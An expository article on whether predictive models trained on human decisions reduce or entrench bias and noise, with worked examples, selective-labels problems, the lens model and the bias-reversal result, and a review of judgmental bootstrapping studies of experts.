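# Algorithms trained on human decisions: do they reduce or entrench errors of judgement?

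## Bias, noise and what a model is trained to predict

Courts, hospitals, banks and employers record the decisions their staff make, and developers use those records to train predictive models. Such a model might estimate whether a judge would release a defendant, a doctor would order a test, or a recruiter would invite an applicant to interview. Some of the staff's mistakes vary from person to person, while others are common to nearly everyone who does the job. Whether a model reduces or entrenches these mistakes depends largely on which kind they are and on exactly what the model learned to predict.

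A judgement error is the gap between a person's judgement and the correct answer, or the answer that best serves the person's own stated goal. A decision can be irrational because it is inconsistent or because it defeats the person's own purpose. If a doctor reads the same scan on two days and gives two different diagnoses, we can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the patient's condition. A lender who wants her loans repaid defeats her own purpose if she turns away applicants who are safer than the ones she accepts. A disagreement about values is not irrational in either sense. A judge who sentences harshly because he believes in deterrence may be serving his goal, although he adds to the inconsistency between courtrooms.

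### Bias and noise

Bias is error that goes in the same direction on average across similar cases. Noise is unwanted scatter in judgements of the same or equivalent cases. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016), a magazine article that preceded a book of the same name, compares the two to faults in a bathroom scale. A scale that always reads four pounds light is biased but not noisy, while one that gives a different reading each time you step on it is noisy. Group prejudice, such as giving Black defendants longer sentences than white defendants in similar cases, is one kind of bias. Many others have nothing to do with groups, such as a sales team's habit of overestimating next year's sales.

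Statisticians can add the two kinds of error together. Suppose several people judge one case. Write *t* for the true value, *x* for one person's judgement and *m* for the average of all the judgements. Each person's error then splits into two parts:

*x* − *t* = (*m* − *t*) + (*x* − *m*)

The first part is the bias, which everybody shares. The second is that person's own deviation from the average, and across people these deviations sum to zero. Squaring both sides and averaging over people therefore makes the cross term vanish, which leaves

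mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where noise is the standard deviation of the judgements, roughly their typical distance from the average.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise* (2021) gives the example of an invented retailer whose forecasters predict its market share in a region. Their forecasts average 44% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the true share turns out to be 34%. Bias and noise are therefore both 10 points, and the mean squared error is 10² + 10² = 200. Halving either one reduces the error to 125, but halving the noise also raises the share of forecasters who guess too high from 84% to 98%. With no noise, the mean squared error falls to 100, and every forecast is 44%, 10 points too high. A model trained on many people's decisions comes close to this noise-free result, because it tends towards their typical answer for each kind of case.

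The formula needs a true value, and it counts an overestimate as exactly as bad as an underestimate of the same size. The book therefore applies it only to predictions. A prison sentence has no true value, and overestimating a lift's maximum load does far more harm than underestimating it. An analyst applying the formula to many cases has to square the bias in each case before averaging. If judges add a year for one group and take a year off for an equally large group, their average error is zero, but the squared bias is one in every case.

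Noise between people differs from noise within one person. In a study published in 1981, researchers asked 208 US federal judges to sentence the defendants in the same sixteen invented cases. The average sentence was 7.0 years, and according to the calculation in *Noise*, two judges picked at random would differ by an average of 3.8 years on the same case. Part of this variation arose because some judges were harsher overall. A roughly equal part arose because judges ranked the cases differently. One might be harder on repeat offenders, for example, and another on fraudsters.

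The same person can also judge the same case differently on different occasions. Kahneman and colleagues cite software developers whose estimates of the time needed for the same task, made on two separate days, differed by 71% on average. They also cite pathologists whose two ratings of the same biopsies correlated at only 0.61, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Wherever they could measure both, this within-person noise was smaller than the noise between people. The distinction matters for training data because one judge's consistent harshness looks like a regular pattern in his own record and shows up as noise only when his record is compared with his colleagues'.

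Prejudice and noise overlap more than these definitions suggest. *Noise* treats social prejudice as a form of bias, but *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review in the *Michigan Law Review*, raises the objection that a prejudice held by only some judges could equally count as a stable difference between judges, which is a form of noise. Such a prejudice can produce both. If one judge in five adds a year to the sentences of a certain group, the average sentence for that group rises by a fifth of a year, which is bias, and the remaining variation between judges is noise. A model that reproduces the average would give every defendant in the group about ten extra weeks.

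The best-known illustration of noise comes from an insurance company that had hired a consulting firm with ties to two of the book's authors. Executives wrote five detailed cases for underwriters, who set premiums, and five for claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost. Each employee assessed two or three cases alone, without knowing that the study was about variability. For each pair of employees who had assessed the same case, the researchers calculated the difference between their figures as a percentage of the pair's average. Most executives had expected a difference of 10% or less. The median difference was 55% for underwriters and 43% for adjusters. A 55% difference means, for example, that one underwriter sets a premium of $9,500 and another sets $16,700 for the same risk.

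The 2016 article reports similar results for two financial firms, with average differences of 48% and 60%, and experience did not appear to reduce them. These audits covered a handful of cases at unnamed clients, so the exact percentages may not apply to other firms. But it is hard to explain a fivefold gap between the differences managers expected and those the audits found by the choice of cases alone.

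In his *Book review* of *Noise*, the economist John Kay (2021) objects that nobody knows the correct premium for an unusual risk, even after the policy has run out, and that customers in a competitive market shop around among underwriters who see the risk differently. *Noise* concedes the first point, since the audit could measure how widely the quotes scattered but not how much bias they contained. It has a good reply to the second, which is that disagreement between firms may be useful, but disagreement within one firm makes the price depend on which underwriter happens to be free. Kay's objection still matters for anyone who wants to train a model on the quotes, because the audit established that the underwriters were inconsistent, but not whether their average price was a good one.

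### Three training targets

Supervised learning is the standard way to build a predictive model from examples. Each example pairs a set of cues with a label. A cue is a recorded fact about the case, such as a prior conviction or a test score, and the label is the answer the model is trained to give. A training program starts with a rough formula, compares its predictions with the labels, and repeatedly adjusts the formula to shrink the gap. The developer then applies the finished formula to new cases that have cues but no label. The fitting procedure doesn't check whether the labels are right, and it is the same whatever their source. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, notes that a medical label may be a radiologist's opinion, a laboratory measurement, or a stand-in, such as the cost of care used to represent the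 need for it.

Random mistakes in the labels increase the number of examples the developer needs. They also make the model look worse in testing than it is, because some of its apparent errors are errors in the test labels, a point made in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*. Systematic mistakes pass into the predictions, and testing against labels with the same mistakes will not reveal them.

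The training target is the quantity that the labels record. It can be the human decision itself, such as whether a judge released a defendant or a recruiter invited an applicant. A model with this target is a decision-trained model. This target is practical because a decision exists for every case. At the child-maltreatment hotline that motivates *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), staff record whether they screened in each call for investigation, but the later outcome is on file only for the calls they screened in. The drawback is that the target contains whatever errors the staff share.

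A model trained on outcomes, such as missed court dates or loan defaults, can sometimes avoid human error, but the recorded outcome often stands in for something nobody recorded. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, examine arrests, which developers use in place of crimes. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person's record took fewer offences to build up. He is therefore probably less likely to offend again, yet more likely to be arrested again. A model that includes neighbourhood will predict arrests better but may predict crime worse. The researchers demonstrated this on synthetic data, where they could set the true behaviour themselves. Including neighbourhood made predictions of crime worse when neighbourhood had little to do with offending, and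 better when the link was strong enough.

Some targets that look like outcomes are themselves judgements. An employer might train a model to pick out the applicants who go on to pass an interview. The interview comes after the screening decision, but its result is still an interviewer's opinion. Supervisors' ratings raise the same problem. *Artificial or intelligent?*, an article on medical selection, notes that researchers have often used such ratings to check selection tests, partly because there is no agreement on what makes a good doctor. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from a book by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, reports that performance ratings depend more on who does the rating than on the performance. Training on many raters can average out their differences, but it cannot remove a preference they share. Arrests fall between outcomes and judgements, because they depend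 partly on people's conduct and partly on where police officers chose to look.

### Selective labels

Models trained on outcomes face a further difficulty, because outcomes are recorded only for the cases that people let through. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting it as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that made very small loans. Human loan officers approved or refused each application, and the company had repayment data for the loans they approved. If a model would have refused one of those loans, its decision was easy to check, because the borrower had either repaid or defaulted. The company could not check the model's decision to approve someone the officers had refused, because no loan had been made.

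Suppose loan officers approve 600 of 1,000 applicants and 60 of those default, a rate of 10%. A model also approves 600 of the 1,000. The officers had approved 500 of the model's picks, and 50 of those defaulted. The other 100 never got a loan, so there is no record of whether they would have repaid. The model's default rate would be about 8% if all 100 repaid and 25% if none did, so the data alone are not enough to tell whether the model beats the officers.

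Analysts can narrow this range by assuming that refused applicants would have behaved like approved ones with the same recorded cues. The assumption fails if the officers used private information, which the human sees and the model does not, such as how an applicant answered questions in person. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats this combination of missing outcomes and unrecorded facts as the main obstacle to judging whether an algorithm improves on people. Bail records also have missing outcomes, because a detained defendant cannot miss a court date. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples in medical testing, child welfare, hiring, credit and policing.

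### What "better than humans" can mean

A claim that a model outperforms people is incomplete until it names the people. At least five comparisons are in use.

| The model against | What a win for the model shows | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The average person | It makes smaller errors than a typical decision-maker | Removing noise may be enough to win |
| The best person | It exceeds the most skilled decision-maker | The top scorer may have been lucky, so fresh cases are needed |
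| A group's combined judgement | It adds something that averaging people does not | Several people must judge each case independently |
| An outcome-trained model | Learning from decisions beats learning from results | Selective labels and stand-in outcomes |
| A person who has the recommendation | Letting the model decide alone beats using it as advice | People may ignore good advice or follow bad advice |

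In the forecasting example in *Noise*, a typical forecaster has a mean squared error of 200, and a model that perfectly reproduced the forecasters' average would have an error of 100. Averaging four independent forecasts cuts the squared noise to a quarter and gives an error of 125, and averaging 25 gives 104. The model's advantage over a small committee is therefore slight, and is mostly its lower cost.

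Researchers also compare people who have the recommendation with people who do not, and selective labels cause fewer problems in this comparison. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues for trials that randomly assign which cases come with a recommendation. On average, both halves of the trial contain the same share of would-be defaulters. If one half has fewer defaults among its approved loans, it must have more would-be defaulters among its refusals. Researchers can therefore calculate the difference in error between the two halves without seeing what the refused applicants would have done. There is no such balance for a model deciding alone, so the trial gives only a range.

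Accuracy, consistency and equal treatment can also move in different directions, though sometimes they improve together. The US Sentencing Commission based its guidelines of the 1980s largely on average past sentences in ten thousand cases, much as a model trained on judges' decisions would. According to one study cited in *Noise*, the expected difference in sentence length between judges fell from 4.9 months to 3.9. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges grew again, and so did the gap between Black and white defendants convicted of the same crimes. In this case, more consistency went with more equal treatment. Accuracy could not be assessed because nobody could say what the correct sentences were, though many judges thought the guideline sentences too severe.

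Removing noise can also widen the gap between groups. Suppose a lender approves everyone whom its staff score at 50 or above. Staff scores for the same applicant vary in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the scores are accurate for most applicants but 5 points too low for those from one district. Among applicants who deserve a 52, staff approve 38% of those from the district and 58% of the rest. A model that gives each applicant the staff's average score approves none of those from the district and all of the rest. If the two groups are equally large, the share of correct decisions rises from 48% to 50% and decisions become fully consistent, but the gap between the groups widens from 20 points to 100. Among applicants who deserve a 60, staff approve 69% of those from the district and 84% of the rest, while the model approves everyone and so closes the gap. Whether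 the model widens the gap overall depends on how many applicants are near the cut-off.

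## Theory: when copying a judge removes errors and when it keeps them

A decision-trained model never sees the correct answer, yet it can become more accurate than the people it learned from. To see how, write each judgement as

*x* = *t* + *b* + *e*

where *t* is the correct value, *b* is the bias and *e* is the noise, which averages zero. Assume for now that cases with the same cues also have the same correct value. Suppose the records hold *N* judgements of such cases, and the training program looks for the one prediction that makes the average squared gap between prediction and judgement as small as possible. That gap equals the variance of the judgements plus the squared distance between the prediction and their average. Only the distance depends on the prediction, so the best choice is the average itself. As *N* grows the noise cancels out, and the average settles at *t* + *b*.

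Engineers exploit this. *Noise2Noise* (2018) describes how to train networks to restore damaged images without showing them a clean one. *Nonlinear Noise2Noise for Efficient Monte Carlo Denoiser Training* (2025) explains that this works because noisy targets lead to the same result as clean ones, as long as the noise averages to zero.

If the correct value for a case is 100, and judgements of it average 110 with a standard deviation of 20, a typical judge's mean squared error is 10² + 20² = 500. A model that averages 50 such judgements keeps the squared bias of 100 but reduces the noise to 20²/50 = 8, for a total of 108. This removes 78% of the error. If the standard deviation is 2 instead, the judge's error is 104 and the model's is 100.08, a reduction of less than 4%. The two models are about equally accurate, and the first improves more on its judges only because they were less accurate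 to begin with.

Dividing the noise by 50 is right only if the errors in the 50 judgements are independent. Suppose each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.25, perhaps because the judges all decided in the weeks after a notorious crime. The general formula in *Noise2Noise* then gives a remaining noise of 106 rather than 8, and more data from those weeks cannot bring it below 100. The model therefore retains the effect of the judges' temporary mood as a permanent bias.

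A large model can also memorise individual judgements instead of averaging them. Research on weak-to-strong generalisation examines how a powerful "student" model trained on a weaker "teacher" model's labels can outperform the teacher. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, show that this is more likely when the student comes close to the teacher's average prediction. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) studies the effect of training time in a simple kind of neural network. As training continues, the student's bias falls but it picks up more of the teacher's noise, and if training never stops, its error ends up equal to the teacher's. Under the right conditions, stopping earlier produces a student that outperforms its teacher.

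### The most common decision

With yes-or-no decisions, a model that matches past decisions as often as possible gives the most common decision for each kind of case. Suppose staff are right 70% of the time on four fifths of cases and 40% of the time on the rest, and the model can distinguish the two kinds using the available cues. Staff accuracy is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%. The model is right on every case of the common kind and wrong on every case of the rarer kind, so its accuracy is 80%. An employer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss that people in the rarer group have gone from a 40% chance of a correct decision to none. Applying again would not help them, because the model would make the same decision from the same cues.

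A vote among three members of staff changes accuracy in the same directions, but by less. It raises accuracy to 78% on the common kind and lowers it to 35% on the rarer kind, which gives 70% overall. A model that gave each answer as often as the staff do would stay at 64%. Developers can use a setting called temperature to place a language model anywhere between matching those frequencies and always giving the most common answer.

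The averaging argument carries over to yes-or-no decisions if staff are right more than half the time. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out the classic result for labels that are wrong at random with probability *η* (the Greek letter eta). If a decision rule's true error rate is *r*, it will disagree with the labels at a rate of

*η* + *r*(1 − 2*η*)

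With 30% of labels wrong, a rule that errs on 5% of cases disagrees with 32% of the labels, and a rule that errs on 20% disagrees with 38%. The gap between the rules shrinks from 15 percentage points to 6. By the standard formula for sample size, the developer needs about six times as many cases to tell the rules apart reliably than it would with correct labels, and a hundred times as many if 45% of the labels are wrong. Labels may be wrong more often for harder cases, but the most common label is still the right one as long as the error rate stays below one half everywhere.

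When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can be the most common label even if most labels are wrong. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits. With correct training labels, it misread 1.01% of the test digits. When the researchers changed half the labels at random to one of the other nine digits, the error rate rose only to 2.29%, and with 80% of the labels wrong it was 8.23%. At 80%, a fifth of the images of a seven were still labelled "seven", while each wrong digit appeared on only about 9% of them. The researchers changed the labels once, before training, so the network could not average several labels for the same image and had to pool what it learned from similar images. If the wrong labels on those sevens had all been "one", the network would have learned to read sevens as ones.

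Staff who are right more often than not can also mislead a model if they make one kind of mistake more than the other. Suppose a group of loan applicants have cues that give them a 60% chance of repaying. A lender who wants as many correct decisions as possible should approve all of them. If staff wrongly refuse a quarter of those who would repay and wrongly approve a quarter of those who would not, they approve 55% of the group, and the model approves everyone in it. If the staff are more cautious, they might wrongly refuse 40% of the good applicants and wrongly approve only 10% of the bad ones. Their overall error rate rises only from 25% to 28%, but they now approve just 40% of the group, so the model refuses everyone.

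Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, worked out exactly when this happens. Let *q* be the chance that the correct answer is yes, *ρ*₁ the chance of a wrong label when it is yes, and *ρ*₀ the chance of a wrong label when it is no. Provided that *ρ*₀ and *ρ*₁ add up to less than 1, the best rule for the recorded labels is also the best rule for the truth if

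(*ρ*₁ − *ρ*₀) / [(2*q* − 1)(1 − *ρ*₀ − *ρ*₁)] < 1

For the cautious lender's borderline applicants, the left-hand side is 3, so the model gets them wrong. For applicants with a 90% chance of repaying, the left-hand side is 0.75, and the model correctly approves them. Lopsided mistakes therefore harm people near the borderline most.

Some methods fail even when mistakes are equally likely in either class. Cannings and colleagues simulated data in which one class made up 10% of cases, and flipped 30% of all labels at random. As the data grew, two flexible methods approached the lowest possible error rate, 7.0%. Linear discriminant analysis, an older method that draws a straight boundary between two groups, kept a higher error rate. It uses the size of each class to place the boundary, and the flips had raised the rare class's apparent share of the data to 34%.

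A developer usually cannot detect these problems from the decisions alone. A 40% approval rate could come from cautious staff whose applicants repay 60% of the time, or from perfect staff whose applicants repay 40% of the time. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that this ambiguity affects most classification problems when nobody knows how often the labels are wrong. Real human errors are also harder for a model to overcome than random ones. In the experiments of *Trained Model in Supervised Deep Learning is a Conditional Risk Minimizer* (2022), networks coped fairly well with 30% of labels wrong, but they tolerated uniformly random errors better than biased errors or errors that imitated a person misreading an image.

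### What the judge knows and the model does not

So far the judges have had no private information. Psychologists study its effect with the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik. They fit two regressions, or weighted sums, to the same cues. One predicts the judge's judgements and the other predicts the actual outcomes. The lens model equation, published in 1964, then splits the judge's accuracy into parts:

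*r*ₐ = *G*·*R*ₑ·*R*ₛ + *C*·√(1 − *R*ₑ²)·√(1 − *R*ₛ²)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *r*ₐ | The judge's accuracy: the correlation between judgements and outcomes |
| *R*ₑ | How predictable the outcome is: the correlation between outcomes and the best weighted sum of the cues |
| *R*ₛ | The judge's consistency: the correlation between her judgements and the weighted sum that best fits them |
| *G* | How well her weights match the best ones: the correlation between the two regressions' predictions |
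| *C* | The correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained |

Replacing an expert with a regression fitted to her judgements is known as judgmental bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the statistical resampling method called bootstrapping. The regression applies her weights with perfect consistency, so *R*ₛ becomes 1, the second term becomes zero, and the accuracy is *G*·*R*ₑ. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, measure the benefit of the replacement as *G*·*R*ₑ − *r*ₐ. The model removes the judge's noise, along with anything useful in her departures from her own rule, but it keeps any mistakes in her weights because *G* does not change.

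*C* measures how useful those departures were. Suppose a parole officer rates some prisoners as safer than their records suggest. If those prisoners do reoffend less than their records predict, *C* is positive. If her departures are pure noise, *C* is zero. A positive *C* can come from private information, such as what a prisoner said in an interview, or from using the recorded cues in ways that a weighted sum cannot express, such as treating a past offence as serious only if it was recent. A more flexible model could learn such rules, but it could not learn what was said in the interview.

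With *G* = 0.8, *R*ₑ = 0.7, *R*ₛ = 0.75 and *C* = 0.1, the judge's accuracy is 0.47 and the model's is 0.56. If *C* is 0.5, the model's accuracy is still 0.56, but the judge's rises to 0.66. The two accuracies are equal when *C* is about 0.30. For a more consistent judge, with *R*ₛ = 0.9, they are equal when *C* is about 0.18, because the model has less noise to remove.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected these statistics for 259 tasks. The averages for *G*, *R*ₑ and *R*ₛ were all close to 0.8, and the average *C* was only 0.05, which favours the model. However, many of the tasks were laboratory exercises that gave participants no access to extra information, and the researchers assumed that *C* was zero where a paper did not report it. *C* averaged 0.17 in tasks with experts, against 0.03 with novices. It was also higher when judges had to find or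 assess the cues themselves (0.13) than when the experimenter supplied them (0.03). Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded that bootstrapping improves judgements "slightly under almost any realistic task conditions". This is reasonable to expect when judges and the model have the same information, but less so when experts meet the people they are judging.

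The equation also does not capture some errors. It uses correlations, so a judge whose estimates are always exactly 10 too high gets a perfect score of 1, and so does a model that copies her.

### How a model can reverse prejudice

Private information also affects whether a model inherits group prejudice. Rambachan and Roth (2019) show in *Bias In, Bias Out* that a model trained on a prejudiced person's records can inherit the prejudice or reverse it, depending on the training target.

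Their main example is police searches. To see the effect in numbers, suppose that half the pedestrians in each of two groups behave nervously. Of the nervous ones, 40% carry contraband, and of the calm ones, 10%, so the overall rate is 25% in both groups. Officers notice the behaviour but don't record it. They search white pedestrians only if the chance of finding something is at least 30%, and Black pedestrians if it is at least 5%. They therefore search half the white pedestrians, all of them nervous, and every Black pedestrian. Three models trained on the resulting records would make these predictions:

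| Training target | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Whether officers searched the person | 50% | 100% |
| Whether officers searched and found contraband, with everyone unsearched counted as "no" | 20% | 25% |
| Whether the search found contraband, using searched people only | 40% | 25% |

The decision-trained model copies the officers' prejudice. Counting unsearched people as carrying nothing also makes Black pedestrians look riskier, because the officers didn't search calm white pedestrians and so never found what they were carrying. The model trained only on completed searches rates white pedestrians as riskier, because its data includes only those white pedestrians whose behaviour aroused suspicion but a cross-section of all Black pedestrians. If the police used this model and searched anyone with a predicted risk of 30% or more, they would search every white pedestrian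 and no Black ones.

Rambachan and Roth prove a general result: the more prejudiced officers are against a group, the harsher a model trained on their search decisions is towards that group, and the more lenient a model trained on the results of completed searches is. They call the second effect bias reversal. It also occurs in hiring, where prejudice leaves fewer members of the group in the data, rather than more as it does in searches. If a manager sets a higher bar for Black applicants, those who are hired tend to be stronger in ways the file doesn't show. A model trained on employees' performance then rates Black applicants more highly than if the manager had been fair.

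Bias reversal depends on several assumptions. Outcomes must be recorded only for the people searched, and the officers must have private information that helps them predict those outcomes. Without that information, searched people would be no riskier than others with the same cues, and the prejudice would not affect the predictions. The officers must also rank people within each group by their real risk, with some random error, and search one group at a lower level of risk. Stereotypes that distort the ranking could lead to other results. Recorded outcomes must also be accurate, which they aren't if officers plant evidence on Black suspects or overlook it on white ones. The model must be able to use race, or cues that reveal it. If it has only weak clues to race, the effect can go in either direction.

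Rambachan and Roth tested the result on records of New York's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, which include more than 350,000 searches. They treated the officers' stated reasons for each stop as the private information. They simulated prejudice by deleting the results of the least promising searches, with a lower bar for Black pedestrians than for white ones, so that Black people's share of the remaining searches ranged from 80% to 95%. As the prejudice grew, the model trained on search results placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half, and the other two models placed more. This shows that the effect is large enough to matter with real cues. It doesn't show that New York's officers behaved as the theory assumes, because the researchers built that behaviour into the data.

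Reversing the bias does not make the model fair. In the example above, the true rate is 25% in both groups, but the model trained on completed searches is badly wrong about white pedestrians. Inconsistent officers would have left better data, because they would also have searched some calm white pedestrians. In the economist Bo Cowgill's model of hiring, noise serves as exploration in the same way.

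### When one decision leads to the next

An analyst can treat each bail decision as separate, but when a doctor manages a long illness, each decision changes the situation in which she makes the next. Robots and language models also make chains of decisions, and developers often train them by behaviour cloning, which means fitting a model to an expert's recorded action in each situation. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), the main weakness of this method is that a small error, such as a slightly misaligned grasp, can put a robot in a position that no demonstration covered. A low error rate on the recorded actions therefore does not guarantee success at the task.

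Suppose a copied policy makes a mistake in 0.1% of decisions, and a chain has 100 steps. If mistakes were isolated, there would be 0.1 per chain on average. If the first mistake leads to unfamiliar situations in which every later decision is also wrong, the average is about 5, and doubling the length of the chain roughly quadruples it. Theorists long regarded this compounding as unavoidable in behaviour cloning, but work from 2024 showed that the right training method can avoid it, provided that the recorded expert makes no mistakes.

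Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, studied experts who make mistakes. In their model, the expert usually follows a good policy but departs from it with a fixed probability at each step, and the learner tries to match the good policy rather than the recorded behaviour. If the expert errs at 5% of steps, about one in 13 recorded chains of 50 steps is free of mistakes, but only one in 28,500 chains of 200 steps is. The records therefore contain very little evidence of what to do late in a chain that has gone well. The researchers proved that, in the worst case, the number of recorded chains a learner needs grows exponentially with their length, even if the learner knows how often and in what way the expert errs.

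The learner needs far less data if it can act for itself while the expert says what to do in each situation it reaches. Some of the expert's answers will be wrong, but a wrong answer doesn't send the rest of the chain off course, because the learner's own action determines what happens next. The noise can then average out at each step, as it does for separate decisions, and the number of chains needed grows roughly with the square of their length. The researchers tested this on a small language model that had to add 31 numbers in modular arithmetic, writing out its working. The teacher had a 20% chance of making a mistake at each step, and everything it wrote after its first mistake was random. A model trained on the teacher's written solutions learned nothing from more than a million examples. Models trained on the teacher's answers about their own working reached perfect accuracy, but only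 if they always took the step to which they gave the highest probability. Those that chose their steps partly at random also learned nothing.

These experiments were small and the noise was artificial. The method also needs an expert who can answer questions, so it cannot be used on old court or hospital records. And it has the same weakness as taking the most common decision. When the learner does not know how the expert errs, Sriraman and colleagues guarantee success only if the good policy always prescribes a single action and *η*(1 + *ρ*) is below 1. Here *η* is the expert's error rate and *ρ* is the largest share of the errors that can fall on any one action. If the errors are spread evenly over ten actions, the expert can be wrong up to 90% of the time. If they all fall on the same action, the expert must be right more than half the time, because otherwise the learner hears the wrong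 action at least as often as the right one.

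## Comparisons of experts with regression models of their judgements

In the 1960s psychologists began to test judgmental bootstrapping on working professionals. They fitted regression equations to the judgements of clinicians, admissions committees and lenders, then checked whether the experts or the equations predicted outcomes more accurately. Most of these studies are small, but they compare each expert with a model of their own judgements, on cases whose outcomes the researchers knew.

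### Building a model of an expert

Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, sets out the procedure. An analyst asks the expert which facts she uses and records them as numbers for a set of cases. The expert judges each case. The analyst then runs a regression that predicts her judgements from the cues, which gives an equation of the form

*Y* = *a* + *b*₁*X*₁ + *b*₂*X*₂ + … + *b*ₙ*X*ₙ

where *Y* is the predicted judgement, each *X* is a cue, each *b* is the weight on that cue and *a* is a constant. For a new case, the analyst enters the cues and uses *Y* in place of the expert's opinion. Two applicants with the same grades and references now get the same score, even if the expert would have read one file on Monday morning and the other late on Friday. Nobody needs to know how any case turned out, so the method also suits decisions whose results arrive late or never. Armstrong recommends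 using more than 100 real cases, keeping the number of cues small, and modelling at least five experts.

A regression can reproduce a judge's decisions without revealing much about how the judge thinks. In *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*, Rorer programmed a computer to judge applicants by eleven rules, each using three cues. Some of the rules, such as avoiding anyone with a single weak area, came from members of an admissions committee. Even when the computer multiplied the cues together, a weighted sum reproduced its decisions with a correlation of 0.88. The fit was worse for rules that take one cue at a time and stop at the first clear signal, and it breaks down if one cue reverses the meaning of another.

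In 1917, before this method had a name, a researcher called Hughes had experts rate 500 ears of corn, as they did each spring to predict the size of the crop, and fitted a model to a typical expert's ratings. Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, built on this work in a 1923 article. The model matched the judges closely but correlated only weakly with the actual yield, because the judges put too much weight on the length of the ear. The judges also largely agreed with one another, so there was little noise for the model to remove. Hughes did not report how accurate the judges were, so we can't tell whether the model predicted yield better than they did.

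In 1961 Yntema and Torgerson suggested that judgements computed in advance might be better than those a person makes on the spot. Researchers in several fields then tried this, without knowing of each other's work until the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed it in 1971 and called the method bootstrapping.

### Eleven comparisons

Armstrong found eleven published comparisons of experts with models of their judgements. The model was more accurate in eight, less accurate in one, and tied with the experts in two. The last column of the table gives Armstrong's view of the size of each gain.

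| What the judges predicted | Judges | Cases used to test the model | Gain from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value assigned to drawn ellipses | 6 | Same cases as for fitting | Small |
| Psychosis or neurosis | 29 | New cases | Modest |
| First-year graduate grades | 98 | Same cases | Large |
| Success of doctoral students | 1 committee | Admitted applicants from the same cases | Large |
| Success of insurance sales agents | 16 | New cases | Negligible |
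| Performance of new employees | 3 | Hired applicants from the same cases | Large |
| Disciplinary record of conscripts | 116 | Not specified | Small loss |
| Magazine advertising sales | 13 | Same cases | Large |
| Company bankruptcies | 43 | Same cases | Large |
| Returns on shares | 5 | New cases | Large |
| Loan defaults | 28 | Same cases | None |

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, gives the most detailed figures. He reanalysed the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using only eleven scores from a personality questionnaire. The 861 patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, and their recorded diagnoses served as the correct answers. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated at 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's at 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist whose ratings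 they were fitted to. When Goldberg fitted each model to 123 patients and tested it on the other 738, the model was more accurate than the psychologist in 79% of the comparisons.

Copying a psychologist closed only about a sixth of the gap between the psychologist and the best weighted sum of the same eleven scores, which reached 0.46. Most of the remaining gap arose because the models kept the psychologists' weights, which differed from the best ones.

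Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave 0.35, better than the typical model, and fitting a regression to the average lowered it to 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, and the regression then removed something useful. This was probably some skill in reading combinations of scores that a weighted sum cannot express, since the psychologists saw only the scores and had no private information. In the insurance study, too, a model of the managers' consensus did no better than their combined forecasts.

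The model's main advantage over a group is that it takes less staff time. Armstrong cites a hospital where twelve physicians spent about 64 working days in total choosing interns from 200 applicants. A clerk could have entered the data for a model in less than a day.

The most one-sided result comes from a study by Wiggins and Kohen, in which 98 psychology graduate students predicted the first-year grades of 110 others from ten measures of background, aptitude and personality. The model of each student's judgements predicted grades better than that student did, and most models also beat the best of the 98 and their combined forecast. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979), which gives figures for 80 judges and 90 students, reports an average correlation with actual grades of 0.33 for the judges and 0.50 for their models. When 41 students at the University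 of Oregon did the same task, the correlation rose only from 0.37 to 0.43. None of these judges selected students for a living, so the larger gain may be weak evidence about experienced admissions staff.

Dawes studied the admissions committee of Oregon's psychology department. A model fitted to the committee's decisions on 384 applicants correlated with them at 0.78, and the committee admitted none of the 55% of applicants the model rated lowest. The department could have rejected those applicants by formula without changing any decision. The evidence that the model predicted students' success better than the committee did is much weaker. Armstrong reports that among 19 accepted students who had finished a year, the model's correlation with success was roughly twice the committee's. For students admitted between 1964 and 1967, Dawes gives correlations of 0.25 for the model and 0.19 for the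 committee. The committee's figure is based on only 23 students, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.56. Selective labels are also a problem, because nobody could observe how rejected applicants would have done. And for the 1964–67 students, success meant a good rating from the department's own faculty.

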